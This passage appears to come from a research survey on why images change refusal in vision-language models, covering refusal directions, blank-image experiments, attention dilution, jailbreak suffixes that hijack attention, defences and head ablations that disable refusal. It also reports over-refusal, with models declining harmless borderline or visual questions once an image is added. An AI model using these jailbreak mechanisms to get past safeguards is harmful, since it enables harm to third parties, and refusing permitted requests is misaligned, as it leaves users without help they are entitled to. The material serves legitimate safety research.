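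Comparing the refusal direction with control directions would also help to show how much of this offset is specific to refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) derives a refusal direction from harmless questions that an image cannot answer, and compares it with random directions and with directions computed after shuffling the labels. If images also had large projections onto a direction computed from text prompts with shuffled safe and unsafe labels, the offset would be weak evidence of an effect specific to refusal.

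The captioning task may also understate the separation, because the text of the request is harmless and describing an unsafe picture is not always harmful. A model could identify what such a picture shows without representing the request as one to refuse.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Each study's method would miss what the other found, so a model could have both problems. Guo and colleagues remove the part of the drift that lies along the refusal direction before they analyse it. Their separability measure would not detect an offset anyway, because adding the same amount to every projection leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. D'Incà and colleagues measure positions only along the refusal direction, so their separation score and steering rule do not account for the direction of the rest of the shift.

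Drift is supposed to explain why models answer harmful requests when nobody intervenes, whereas the offset explains why steering with the text direction goes wrong. The offset cannot explain jailbreaks in the same way, because it points towards refusal and Zou and colleagues report a shift away from refusal. MARS centres the hidden state only to calculate how far to steer, then adds that amount to the original, uncentred state.

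The offset shows that the same projection onto the refusal direction can mean different things for text and images. Without steering, Gemma refuses almost no safe images, even though their hidden states lie far towards refusal compared with those of text prompts. Either its later layers adjust for the image, or refusal depends on something that this direction doesn't capture.

The shorter refusal vectors in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* suggest that images do more than add an offset. A difference of means cancels any shift that the two groups share, so neither an offset nor a drift that is the same for every input would change the vector's length. The groups can move closer together, shortening the vector, only if the images affect them differently, either directly or through what later layers do with the shifted states.

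### A measurement that would decide

To compare the two explanations, researchers would need to test one model and one refusal direction on the same harmful and harmless requests, presented both as text and with images. They could first measure the gap between refused and answered requests along that direction. An offset would leave the gap as wide as it is for text, and moving the boundary would solve the problem. If the gap narrowed while the spread within each group stayed the same, no boundary would separate the two groups as well as one does for text.

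This would show which change had happened, but not which one affects behaviour. To find out, the researchers could split the average shift into a part along the refusal direction and a part perpendicular to it. They would subtract each part separately and compare the effect with that of subtracting a random vector of the same length. If the perpendicular part matters, removing it should restore refusal of harmful requests and widen the gap in later layers. If only the part along the refusal direction matters, removing the perpendicular part should have no more effect than removing the random vector.

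Guo and colleagues provide some of this evidence by also testing ShiftDC, Zou and colleagues' method for removing the part along the refusal direction, on their three models. ShiftDC lowered attack success too, which suggests that both parts matter, but it left the models barely able to answer on some audio tasks. The two methods differ in more than the part they remove. For example, ShiftDC uses a text version of each input, such as a caption, while the drift correction uses one average direction for all inputs.

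In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) come closer to the measurement described here. At three layers in each of five models, they compared a refusal direction computed from text with the average shift in hidden states caused by a harmless image. The cosine similarity was positive in all 15 cases, with a mean of 0.35 and a range of 0.17 to 0.65. They don't state which way their refusal direction points, but subtracting it made refusal more common, so it apparently points towards answering. If so, these images moved hidden states away from refusal, unlike those in the study by D'Incà and colleagues.

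At the mean value of 0.35, a shift of length 1 has a component of 0.35 along the refusal direction and 0.94 perpendicular to it. The large perpendicular component doesn't favour the drift explanation, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any vector is mostly perpendicular to any given direction. The component along the refusal direction is more surprising, because it is 15 to 25 times as large as expected by chance.

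Yin and colleagues also subtracted the average shift at a single layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, doing this at layer 16 raised the refusal rate on prompts with jailbreak images from 15.9% to 61.9%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. The shift worked better than the random vector in 13 of the 15 cases. These rates are based on refusal phrases at the start of the answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, it classed 81% to 95% of them as refusals before any shift was subtracted, so the average gain fell from 41 points to 8.

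The subtracted shift contains one part along the refusal direction and another perpendicular to it, so the result does not show which part was responsible. The refusal direction was also subtracted by itself, but scaled to the length of the whole shift. Because the cosine similarity between the shift and the refusal direction is 0.35, this was nearly three times the length of the part that the image adds along that direction. Subtracting each part at its actual length, with the same random control, would test their effects separately.

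## Does an image always make refusal less likely?

In LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, even a blank image makes refusal less likely. In some newer models it makes refusal more likely, and they refuse harmless questions that they would answer if given only the text.

### One blank image for every request

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent each request to a model twice, once as text alone and once with a blank white image. They used the same text both times and the same image file for every request, so the image carried no information about any particular request. They tested four commercial models, none of which was its developer's strongest at the time.

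They used three sets of 100 harmless prompts. The neutral ones are everyday instructions. The borderline ones come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, and sound harmful but are not. The third set covers the same topics as a collection of harmful requests. GPT-5 mini judged which responses were refusals. The refusal rates, in percent, changed as follows when the blank image was added:

| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Same topics as harmful requests |
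|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

The borderline sample covered only two of OR-Bench's ten categories, deception and harassment. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the three models that had shown an increase, using 300 prompts spread over all ten categories. The increases were slightly larger this time, at 52, 36 and 35 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge of the same responses, they were 57, 34 and 35 points.

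With the blank image, only Flash-Lite refused noticeably more neutral prompts. If the extra refusals were just complaints about the image that the judge miscounted, the other models should have refused more neutral prompts too. A line drawing of a rabbit also raised refusal of borderline prompts in the same three models, by 31 to 52 points.

### A shift in the threshold

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as a shift in the threshold for refusing. Suppose a model gives each request a score and refuses if the score is above 8. Neutral requests score between 0 and 2. Borderline requests are spread evenly between 4 and 9, so the model refuses 20% of them. If an image adds 3 to every score, the borderline requests score between 7 and 12 and the model refuses 80% of them, but it still answers all the neutral ones.

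Lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 would have the same result. We therefore can't tell from refusal rates whether the image makes requests seem more harmful to the model or lowers the model's threshold for refusing. The study measured only behaviour, not hidden states. An offset along the refusal direction, like the one D'Incà and colleagues describe, could produce this pattern, but so could other mechanisms.

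A lower threshold should also prevent some harmful answers. On harmful prompts from the same benchmark, the blank image reduced the attack success rate from 18% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 11% to 5% for Flash-Lite and from 6% to 1% for GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o mini reduction, five prompts out of 100, was not statistically significant. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 14% to 13%. For Claude, the image prevented 18 harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts but added 51 refusals per 100 borderline prompts.

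Extra caution could make sense if people attach images to risky requests more often than to ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they argue that such caution shouldn't depend on which uninformative image a user attaches. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size, but every image they tried affected GPT-4o mini about equally.

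They also told the models that the image was a placeholder and should be ignored. This reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 points in the three models that had reacted to the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash had not reacted to it, but its refusal of borderline prompts rose from 15% to 47% when the blank image came with this instruction.

That model's refusal rate changed even when there was no image. A system prompt saying only "Respond to the text of the request" raised the rate from 14% to 24%, and adding a sentence about disregarding "any file attached" raised it to 40%. Replacing "file" with "image" made no difference. For this model, at least, mentioning an attachment can affect refusal more than including an actual picture does.

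### Open models move in both directions

A commercial service may run a separate moderation filter, which could be responsible for the extra refusals. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran seven open models on their own servers without any filter. The table gives percentages without and with the blank image:

| Model | Borderline prompts refused | Attack success on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
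| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72 → 80 | 2 → 2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 → 13 | not reported |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

Three changes in this table are both large and statistically clear: the rise in refusal for Qwen3-VL, and the rises in attack success for Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5. Gemma's increase in refusal was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

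Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL more closely because it had the largest effect among the five models they scanned. Choosing a model this way can exaggerate an effect, but three separate measurements gave increases of 32, 28 and 29 points. An image can therefore make a model refuse more without a moderation filter, although a filter may still contribute to the commercial results.

The LLaVA-1.5 result agrees with the increase Wei and colleagues report for a blank image, but is somewhat larger. Averaging over models can hide opposite effects like these, which may be one reason *MMJailBench* found a difference of only two points.

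An image also makes the input longer, and long inputs might affect refusal by themselves. To test this on Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues padded borderline prompts with a harmless filler sentence until the text had gained about as many tokens as an image would add. The model refused 54% of the unpadded prompts. The rates with padding and with images were:

| Tokens added | Refused with filler text | Refused with a blank image |
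|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

Input length can't explain the increase, because filler never raised refusal above the original rate. Larger blank images raised refusal further, so the number of visual tokens might matter, but the experiment doesn't show which property of the visual input is responsible.

Even within one model, the direction of an image's effect can depend on how the request is written. On another set of harmful requests, the blank image reduced attack success on Qwen3-VL from 17% to 7% when the requests were in plain language. When the requests were disguised as code, attack success rose from 63% to 73% with the image, though this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

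When the ten plain requests whose outcome changed were sent without the image, Qwen3-VL opened each answer with a refusal but then supplied the harmful content. With the image, it kept to the refusal. The image therefore changed what the model did after the first sentence, which an analysis of the last input token could easily miss.

### Declining questions that a model can answer

Some studies also count it as refusal when a model declines to answer because it is unsure. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) kept the picture and question the same and changed only the instructions. In the default prompt, they asked for a concise answer. In the cautious one, they told the model to answer only if the evidence was clearly visible, and otherwise to say that it could not determine the answer from the image.

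They used 2,000 harmless questions from each of three collections. VQA-v2 has general questions about photographs, GQA has questions about objects and how they relate, and POPE asks whether an object is present. The percentages of questions that each model declined under the default and cautious prompts were:

| Model | VQA-v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 → 32 | 0 → 28 | 0 → 56 |
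| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0 → 13 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 4 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7 → 44 | 4 → 40 | 6 → 36 |

The paper labels these numbers as percentages but prints them as fractions, so Qwen3-VL's abstention rate of 0.32 on VQA-v2 means 32%. A later table confirms this: the shares of correct answers, abstentions and incorrect answers are 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05, which add up to 1.

Gupta and Chakraborty call this safety-induced abstention, but the questions are harmless, such as where a bus is. The cautious prompt tells the model to be honest about missing evidence, and *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* treats refusals due to missing evidence separately from safety refusals. It uses the term "policy spillover" for cases where a model refuses a harmless visual question on safety grounds.

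To check whether a model that abstains still uses the picture, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred it heavily and measured the effect on the first word of the response. If $z^{\ell}$ is the score that layer $\ell$ gives to this word, the visual influence is

$$V^{\ell} = z^{\ell}_{\text{clear}} - z^{\ell}_{\text{blurred}}.$$

The influence persisted through the layers when models abstained, although according to captions in the appendix it was weaker in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that models can detect the answer and still abstain.

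When a model abstains, its first word may be the "Not" of "Not visible". If blurring the picture changes the score for "Not", this shows that the picture still affects the output, but not that the model has worked out the answer. Measuring the score of the correct answer's first word would test that more directly.

Their steering experiment gives better evidence. They computed a direction from the average hidden state of abstentions minus that of answers, both under the cautious prompt, and subtracted it while the model responded. For Qwen3-VL, the results in percent were:

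| Questions | Correct | Declined | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |

On VQA-v2, correct answers rose by 18 points and incorrect ones by 5, so the model probably could have answered many of the questions it declined. On POPE, which has yes-or-no questions, incorrect answers rose slightly more than correct ones, roughly as they would if the model were guessing. Many of the abstentions on POPE may therefore have been justified.

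Every input in this study includes an image, so the study can't show whether adding one makes refusal more or less likely. The study's refusal direction may also differ from the direction for refusing harmful requests, since Joad and colleagues found that directions for different kinds of refusal are only partly similar.

### Towards "safe" or towards "refuse"?

Studies of hidden states disagree about direction as well. Zou and colleagues found that images move requests towards "safe", whereas D'Incà and colleagues found that both safe and unsafe images lie towards "refuse". Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

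| Possible reason | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model generation | LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, from 2023 | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, from 2025 | In behaviour only |
| Safety training | Varies with the model | Varies with the model | Not separately |
| Contrast sets | Harmless and harmful text, with captions | Answered harmless and refused harmful text, without captions | In part |
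| Reference point | The same request with a caption | None; position is measured directly | No |
| Layer | Layer 15 for the main plot | The layer where steering best separated safe from unsafe images | In part |

The difference in reference point may be enough to reconcile the two findings. Suppose a harmful request with a caption has a projection of 9 onto the refusal direction, and replacing the caption with an image lowers it to 7. From the same hidden states, D'Incà and colleagues would record a strong positive projection, while Zou and colleagues would record a movement of 2 towards "safe".

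D'Incà and colleagues plot text prompts alongside the images, but the prompts contain different requests, so they don't show where the image inputs would lie without their images. The captioning instruction may account for part of the image inputs' position. If the coloured images used for centring came with the same instruction, subtracting their average removed the instruction's effect as well as the images' effect.

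Yin and colleagues also measured how hidden states moved rather than where they were. Their images apparently moved these states away from refusal, which fits the idea that the reference point matters.

The reference point cannot explain the behavioural results, because Zhang and colleagues compared responses to the same text with and without an image in every model. Adding a blank image made LLaVA-1.5 answer more harmful requests and made Qwen3-VL refuse more harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results and those of Zou and colleagues are "two signs of one effect". This is plausible, since Zou and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5 and D'Incà and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL. However, none of these studies measured the movement in both models with the same method.

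A model's generation is a poor explanation by itself. Across three generations of Qwen, the blank image raised refusal of borderline prompts by 8, 1 and 28 points, and each new release changed the vision encoder and training data as well as the safety training. Safety training could still be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues describe Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5, the two models that became less safe, as weakly trained for safety. However, the effect ranged from none to an increase of 32 points across four models that they gave the same rough safety rating, and they could not run an open model with strong safety training.

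The choice of prompts for computing the direction seems less likely to reverse the sign, because both groups compare harmful with harmless text. Guo and colleagues also found that directions computed from different input formats are very similar, though they did not test different sources of prompts. A reversal between layers would be surprising, because Yin and colleagues found the same sign at all three layers they examined in each model.

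Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B are open, so researchers could run the borderline prompts through each model with and without the blank image and measure how far the image moves the hidden states along a refusal direction computed from text. If the hidden states match the models' behaviour, the image should move them towards refusal in Qwen3-VL and away from it in LLaVA-1.5. In Qwen3-VL, the movement should also grow with image size, as the refusal rate does.

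## What do changes in attention explain?

Attention is the only step at which the last input token receives information from the rest of the prompt, so it is a natural place to look for the cause of safety failures. One possible explanation is that a model fails to refuse when the tokens that determine its answer attend too little to the tokens that make the request harmful. An image could cause this just by adding hundreds of tokens that compete for attention. That would explain why even a blank image makes LLaVA-1.5 answer harmful requests more often, but not why a blank image makes Qwen3-VL refuse more often.

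### Measuring attention to harm

Most studies start from the last input token, at position $n$. For a group of tokens $S$, such as the harmful words, the visual tokens or the system prompt, they add up the attention weights that this token gives to the group in head $h$ of layer $\ell$:

$$A_S^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{nj}^{\ell,h}.$$

A model has hundreds of attention heads, and studies differ in whether they measure them separately or together. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) divide each head's attention to a harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt by the same head's attention to the request alone. This puts all heads on one scale, but a head that drops from 0.2% to 0.1% counts as much as one that drops from 60% to 30%. *LongGuard* (2026) instead averages the weights over all heads and layers, which can hide a change in a few important heads.

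### Dilution

Attention to a request can fall even if nothing in the image is harmful or adversarial. Suppose that a request has 20 tokens and that one head gives each of them a score $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k}$ of 2. With nothing else in the input, the request holds all of the attention. Now add a blank image with 576 visual tokens, as many as LLaVA-1.5 uses, each with a score of 0. Each text token contributes $e^2 \approx 7.39$ to the total and each visual token contributes $e^0 = 1$, so the text's share becomes

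$$\frac{20 \times 7.39}{20 \times 7.39 + 576 \times 1} \approx 0.20.$$

The request has lost four fifths of its attention to an empty picture. The size of this loss depends on how much higher the head scores the request than the picture. If the text tokens had scores of 8, they would keep 99% of the attention. Dilution should therefore mainly affect heads that spread their attention widely.

*LongGuard* measured dilution in text-only guardrails, models that classify content as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the token where the guardrail makes its decision attended less to an unsafe passage. When the added text repeated the unsafe passage instead, attention to it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250. Length alone therefore doesn't reduce attention to unsafe content, although many copies of a passage would attract more attention in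 total than one.

Dilution explains models' behaviour less well. Its arithmetic applies to any model that uses attention, yet images don't affect all of them in the same way. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models on directly harmful requests, and five refused more than 90% of them with a harmful image, a blank image or no image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of the requests without an image and between 88% and 99% with one. A harmful image did lower Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, from 90.7% to 76.9%. But in about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying, it referred to the image before complying, so the image's content probably mattered as well as the number of tokens it added.

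The control images in MMJailBench also suggest that an image's content matters more than the number of tokens it adds. Wang and colleagues found that nature pictures and pure noise images each raised attack success by less than one percentage point on average. Pictures related to the request raised it by 8 to 13 points. If the images add similar numbers of tokens, dilution by token count should raise attack success by similar amounts. The filler-text test by Zhang and colleagues also counts against dilution in Qwen3-VL, since the longest filler left refusal unchanged.

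### Attention slipping in text-only jailbreaks

The content of a jailbreak can also draw attention away from a request. Arditi and colleagues saw this in eight attention heads of one small model. Hu and colleagues looked for it across all heads in Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 100 harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The first adds a meaningless suffix found by automated search, the second wraps the request in a rewritten scenario, and the third puts invented conversations before the request.

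In Gemma2-9B, the median attention ratio for the suffixes was about 0.8 before the search and 0.3 after it. The ratio also fell in the other three models. The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so dilution by token count could explain the initial 0.8 but not the further fall, which must come from which tokens the suffix contains.

The other kinds of jailbreak have no such starting point, so Hu and colleagues took the finished prompts and replaced all, half, a quarter, an eighth or none of the surrounding text with the placeholder "x". The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. They call this pattern attention slipping. The link between attention and success is a correlation, because replacing the text also removes whatever else makes it persuasive.

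Attention sharpening is a defence that tests whether attention matters by changing it directly. It divides every attention score by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the model turns the scores into weights. This keeps the total attention on the input the same but concentrates it on the tokens with the highest scores. In the dilution example, $T = 0.5$ doubles the text tokens' scores from 2 to 4 and raises their share of attention from 20% to 65%.

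The prompts in the main test had all succeeded as attacks before. A separate test compared the models' answers to harmless instructions with those of an older model, text-davinci-003, and counted how often GPT-4 preferred the new answer. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Attack success | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 → 75 | 79.5 → 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 → 53 | 79.1 → 76.0 |
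| Llama3.1-8B | 100 → 47 | 86.8 → 84.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 100 → 28 | 87.1 → 84.4 |

Some of these attacks might have failed on a second attempt anyway, since the models' outputs are partly random. In a fairer comparison, Hu and colleagues ran a new suffix search against each model with and without the defence. Average attack success fell from 42% to 23% with the defence at $T = 0.2$.

Sharpening seems to help, but it may not work by returning attention to the request. It shifts attention towards the highest-scoring tokens, which may belong to the jailbreak. If ten suffix tokens have scores of 3 and 20 request tokens have scores of 2, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the request's share of their combined attention from 42% to 21%.

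Hu and colleagues recognize this possibility and suggest that the model may then miss the malicious intent, which also neutralizes the attack, presumably because the answer no longer helps with the request. Less attention to the harm would then make the answer safer, the opposite of what the attention account predicts. Their results for sharpening cover attack success and answer quality but not attention to the request, so they don't show whether this happened.

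### When a suffix dominates the last tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, trace the influence of such suffixes more directly. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B, they prevented the template tokens after the prompt from attending to the suffix, and almost all the jailbreaks then failed. When they instead prevented the first words of the response from attending to the suffix, the jailbreaks failed only occasionally.

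They also tried the reverse with activation patching. They paired failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copied the successful run's attention outputs at the template tokens, the last few tokens before the response, into the failed run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, so these jailbreaks work mostly through their effect on those tokens.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes there, they take account of the value vectors as well as the attention weights. If $y_S$ is the sum of the weighted and transformed value vectors for a group of tokens $S$, and $y$ is the sum for all tokens, the group's dominance is

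$$D_S = \frac{y_S \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

For example, if the request contributes $(2, 0)$ and the suffix $(1, 1)$, the total is $(3, 1)$. The request's dominance is $6/10 = 0.6$ and the suffix's is $4/10 = 0.4$. The values for all groups add up to 1, though a group whose contribution points against the total has a negative value.

In the upper half of the layers, suffixes from the automated search had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the attention output, and the request for almost none. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The correlation persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues used only prompts that the model refused, so dominance isn't merely a result of the attack succeeding.

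The model may answer because information about the harm no longer reaches the last tokens, or because the suffix adds information that promotes an answer. Blocking attention to the suffix can't distinguish these explanations, because the attention weights must still add up to 1, so the request receives part of the weight the suffix loses.

In another, more informative experiment, they scaled down the 1% of contributions from the prompt with the largest attention weights to a tenth, leaving the other weights in that layer unchanged. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% in three models. The rest of the request gained no weight at that step, so what the suffix adds seems to matter too. This isn't conclusive, since the scaled contributions may include some from the request, and later layers can respond to the change.

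An automated search chose these suffixes for their effect on the answer, so an ordinary image, such as a blank one, may not behave like them.

### Attention in multimodal models

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares harmful text models reliably refuse with image inputs they wrongly answer. In the layers it associates with refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on text, while visual tokens with a harmful meaning received 2.98% of the attention on the image. The paper concludes that models don't attend enough to visual signs of danger.

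These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of the attention to text and the other a share of the attention to the image. The second also depends on how many visual tokens show the harm. In an image of 576 tokens, an even spread of attention would give 0.9% to 5 harmful tokens and 8.7% to 50, so 2.98% would be well above an even share in the first case and well below it in the second. Comparing answered image inputs with refused ones would avoid this problem.

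The image can also affect the model's response even when the last token attends to it very little. When the image comes first, the text tokens after it can attend to it and collect information about the harm. The last token can then get that information from the text tokens.

*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) provides attention maps for samples from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. Attention to the harmful text in the images was weak for the original question, with or without a safety prompt, but increased when the question also included visual context. But if that context describes the harm in words, the words themselves could make the model safer, whether or not it attends more to the image.

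Wang and colleagues examined a different effect in Gemma 3 12B. Attacks on this model succeeded 71.63% of the time with a picture of an authorization document and 64.68% with a picture of danger. The difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of picture grew with depth, most sharply at layer 42. At that layer, attention from the last input token to the words naming the harmful task and to the visual tokens was lower when the picture was a document.

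Dilution alone doesn't predict this, because the image should gain the attention that the text loses. Here the measured visual tokens lost attention too, so some attention must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to other parts of the request or to the template. Wang and colleagues suggest that signs of authority change how the model interprets the whole context, and that attention shifts as a result.

The comparison has no condition without an image, so the documents may not have reduced attention to the harmful words. Pictures of danger may have increased it instead, because they repeat the harm in the request. The finding also comes from one layer of one model, on examples chosen because documents played a prominent role in them. It is consistent with the attention account but doesn't show that the lower attention caused any jailbreaks.

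### Reweighting the visual tokens

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, intervene on the visual tokens themselves. (This is not the team behind *HiddenDetect*.) They compute a direction $d$ from harmful to harmless text prompts and give each visual token a multiplier between 0 and 1. All the multipliers start at 1, and the method adjusts them for each input to minimize

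$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \frac{f(x(a)) \cdot d}{\|d\|} + \lambda\,\|f(x) - f(x(a))\|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the last token's hidden state for the original input and $f(x(a))$ is the state with multipliers $a$. The first term moves the state towards the harmful side, where the model is more likely to refuse. The second keeps it close to the original.

The method moved harmful inputs from HADES much further towards refusal than ordinary visual questions. Attack success rates, in percent, changed as follows:

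| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA built on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HADES, strongest version | 80.8 → 9.1 | 56.9 → 15.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 71.3 → 6.4 | 70.0 → 3.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench, typography | 75.5 → 5.5 | 72.7 → 3.6 |
| Blank image | 47.3 → 7.3 | 27.7 → 3.6 |

On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, the Llama-2 model's recognition score was unchanged, but its mathematics score fell from 29.2 to 23.8.

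Visual tokens therefore strongly influence whether these models refuse. But the method chooses multipliers by their effect on the hidden state, and the paper reports no attention weights. Scaling a token doesn't necessarily reduce attention to it. If the scaling also shrinks the token's key vector, for example, a negative attention score moves closer to zero and the token receives more attention.

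The multipliers may also be too close to 1 to undo any dilution. Jiang and colleagues use the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01 and find that four steps are enough. In a run this short, AdamW changes each multiplier by only about 0.01 per step, so none should end much below 0.96. Even if that reduced every visual token's part in the attention sum by 4%, the text's share in the dilution example would rise only from 20% to 21%. However, the paper's pseudocode shows ordinary gradient descent, which could take larger steps. The method can also remove the tokens with the lowest multipliers, but varying the share removed from none to half made little difference to attack success.

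If these settings are accurate, the defence works by making a small, precise change to the refusal direction, and its success is little evidence of whether the image had drawn attention away from the text.

Another of their tests suggests that some visual tokens weaken refusal while others carry the content the model needs to give a harmful answer. The model refused more often when they disabled the tokens with the lowest multipliers. When they disabled those with the highest, it often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing, presumably because it could no longer tell what the picture showed. Measuring only the total attention to the image would miss this difference.

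### Can attention weights explain an output?

Researchers have long disagreed about what attention weights can explain. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, on tasks such as text classification. Attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding alternative weights for one prediction proves little, because a network learns its attention together with its other parts. They proposed testing whether attention is useful in a given model, for example by comparing the model's performance with learned attention and with fixed, equal weights.

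Later work on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, added that a large attention weight has little effect if the value vector is short. In the dilution example, the text keeps 20% of the attention and the image gets 80%. If the text's value vectors have length 1, the image's have length 0.1, and all point the same way, the text still contributes more to the output (0.20) than the image does (0.08). Dominance scores like the one Ben-Tov and colleagues use take the length of the value vectors into account. For their suffixes, though, the largest attention weights alone were similarly related to success across requests.

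Measuring contributions still leaves a problem, because hidden states mix information from different tokens across layers. Zhao and colleagues could detect harmfulness from the hidden state at the last token of an instruction. Information about the harm could therefore reach the last token of the input from there, even if that token didn't attend to the harmful words. This matters especially for explicitly harmful inputs, since some jailbroken answers show that the model detected the harm at some stage.

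Signs of a jailbreak can also appear outside attention. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found internal patterns that distinguish jailbreak prompts from benign ones in several models, including Mamba, which works without attention. They caution that finding such a pattern in a layer doesn't show that the layer causes the jailbreak. The Mamba result also doesn't show that refusal can fail without attention, because the patterns may reflect differences between the prompts that are unrelated to refusal.

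The evidence that attention causes jailbreaks is therefore good for those that use optimized suffixes and much weaker for those that use images. To test dilution, researchers could give LLaVA-1.5 a harmful request with a blank image and lower the visual tokens' scores until the text regained most of its attention. In the earlier example, subtracting 3 from each visual score would restore the text's share to 84%. If dilution causes the failure, the model should refuse about as often as it does without the image.

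Such a test would also have to check which heads lose attention. An average over 32 heads falls by one percentage point if every head loses one point, or if a single head loses 32. If refusal depends mainly on that single head, its 32-point loss could stop the model refusing, while a one-point loss in every head might have almost no effect. Ablating heads individually can show whether refusal depends on so few heads.

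## Which heads, layers and tokens carry the safety signal?

Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and ablating a single one can stop it refusing most harmful requests. Researchers have looked for similarly important parts in vision-language models by ablating heads, deleting tokens from a few layers and copying hidden states between runs. They report locations ranging from the second layer to the last third of the network.

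### Heads that refusal depends on

The search began with text-only models. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored each head by how much its ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities for a harmful request $q$. If $p$ is the original distribution and $p_{-h}$ the distribution without head $h$, the score, called Ships, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

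$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid q)\, \log \frac{p(v \mid q)}{p_{-h}(v \mid q)}.$$

Ablating the highest-scoring head for each request raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B.

The score does not distinguish a shift towards compliance from a shift towards a different refusal. Suppose a model starts its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with 0.05 and "Sure" with 0.05. Ablating one head moves 0.40 from "I" to "Sure", and ablating another moves 0.40 from "I" to "Sorry". Both heads score 0.42, but only ablating the first makes compliance more likely. Zhou and colleagues assume that most departures from the usual refusal move towards compliance, and the attack success rates suggest that this often holds for the top heads.

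The Sahara algorithm finds groups of heads that matter across many requests. It collects the top layer's hidden states for a set of harmful requests and extracts their main patterns of variation. A head's score is the angle between these patterns before and after the head is ablated. Sahara builds a group one head at a time, always adding the head that gives the highest score together with those already chosen. In Llama-2, ablating one head raised attack success by 63 and 58 percentage points on two datasets, and ablating three raised it by 72 and 68. Ablating larger groups raised it slightly less, because the model began to produce nonsense, which the judge counted as a failed attack.

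These results depend on how the researchers ablate a head. One method shrinks the head's queries or keys, so that it attends equally to every token available to it. The other shrinks the head's values, so that it outputs almost nothing. When the researchers chose groups of heads separately for each method, the first method raised attack success by more than 60 points on average and the second by at most 2 points. The ten highest-scoring heads under one method barely overlapped with the ten under the other.

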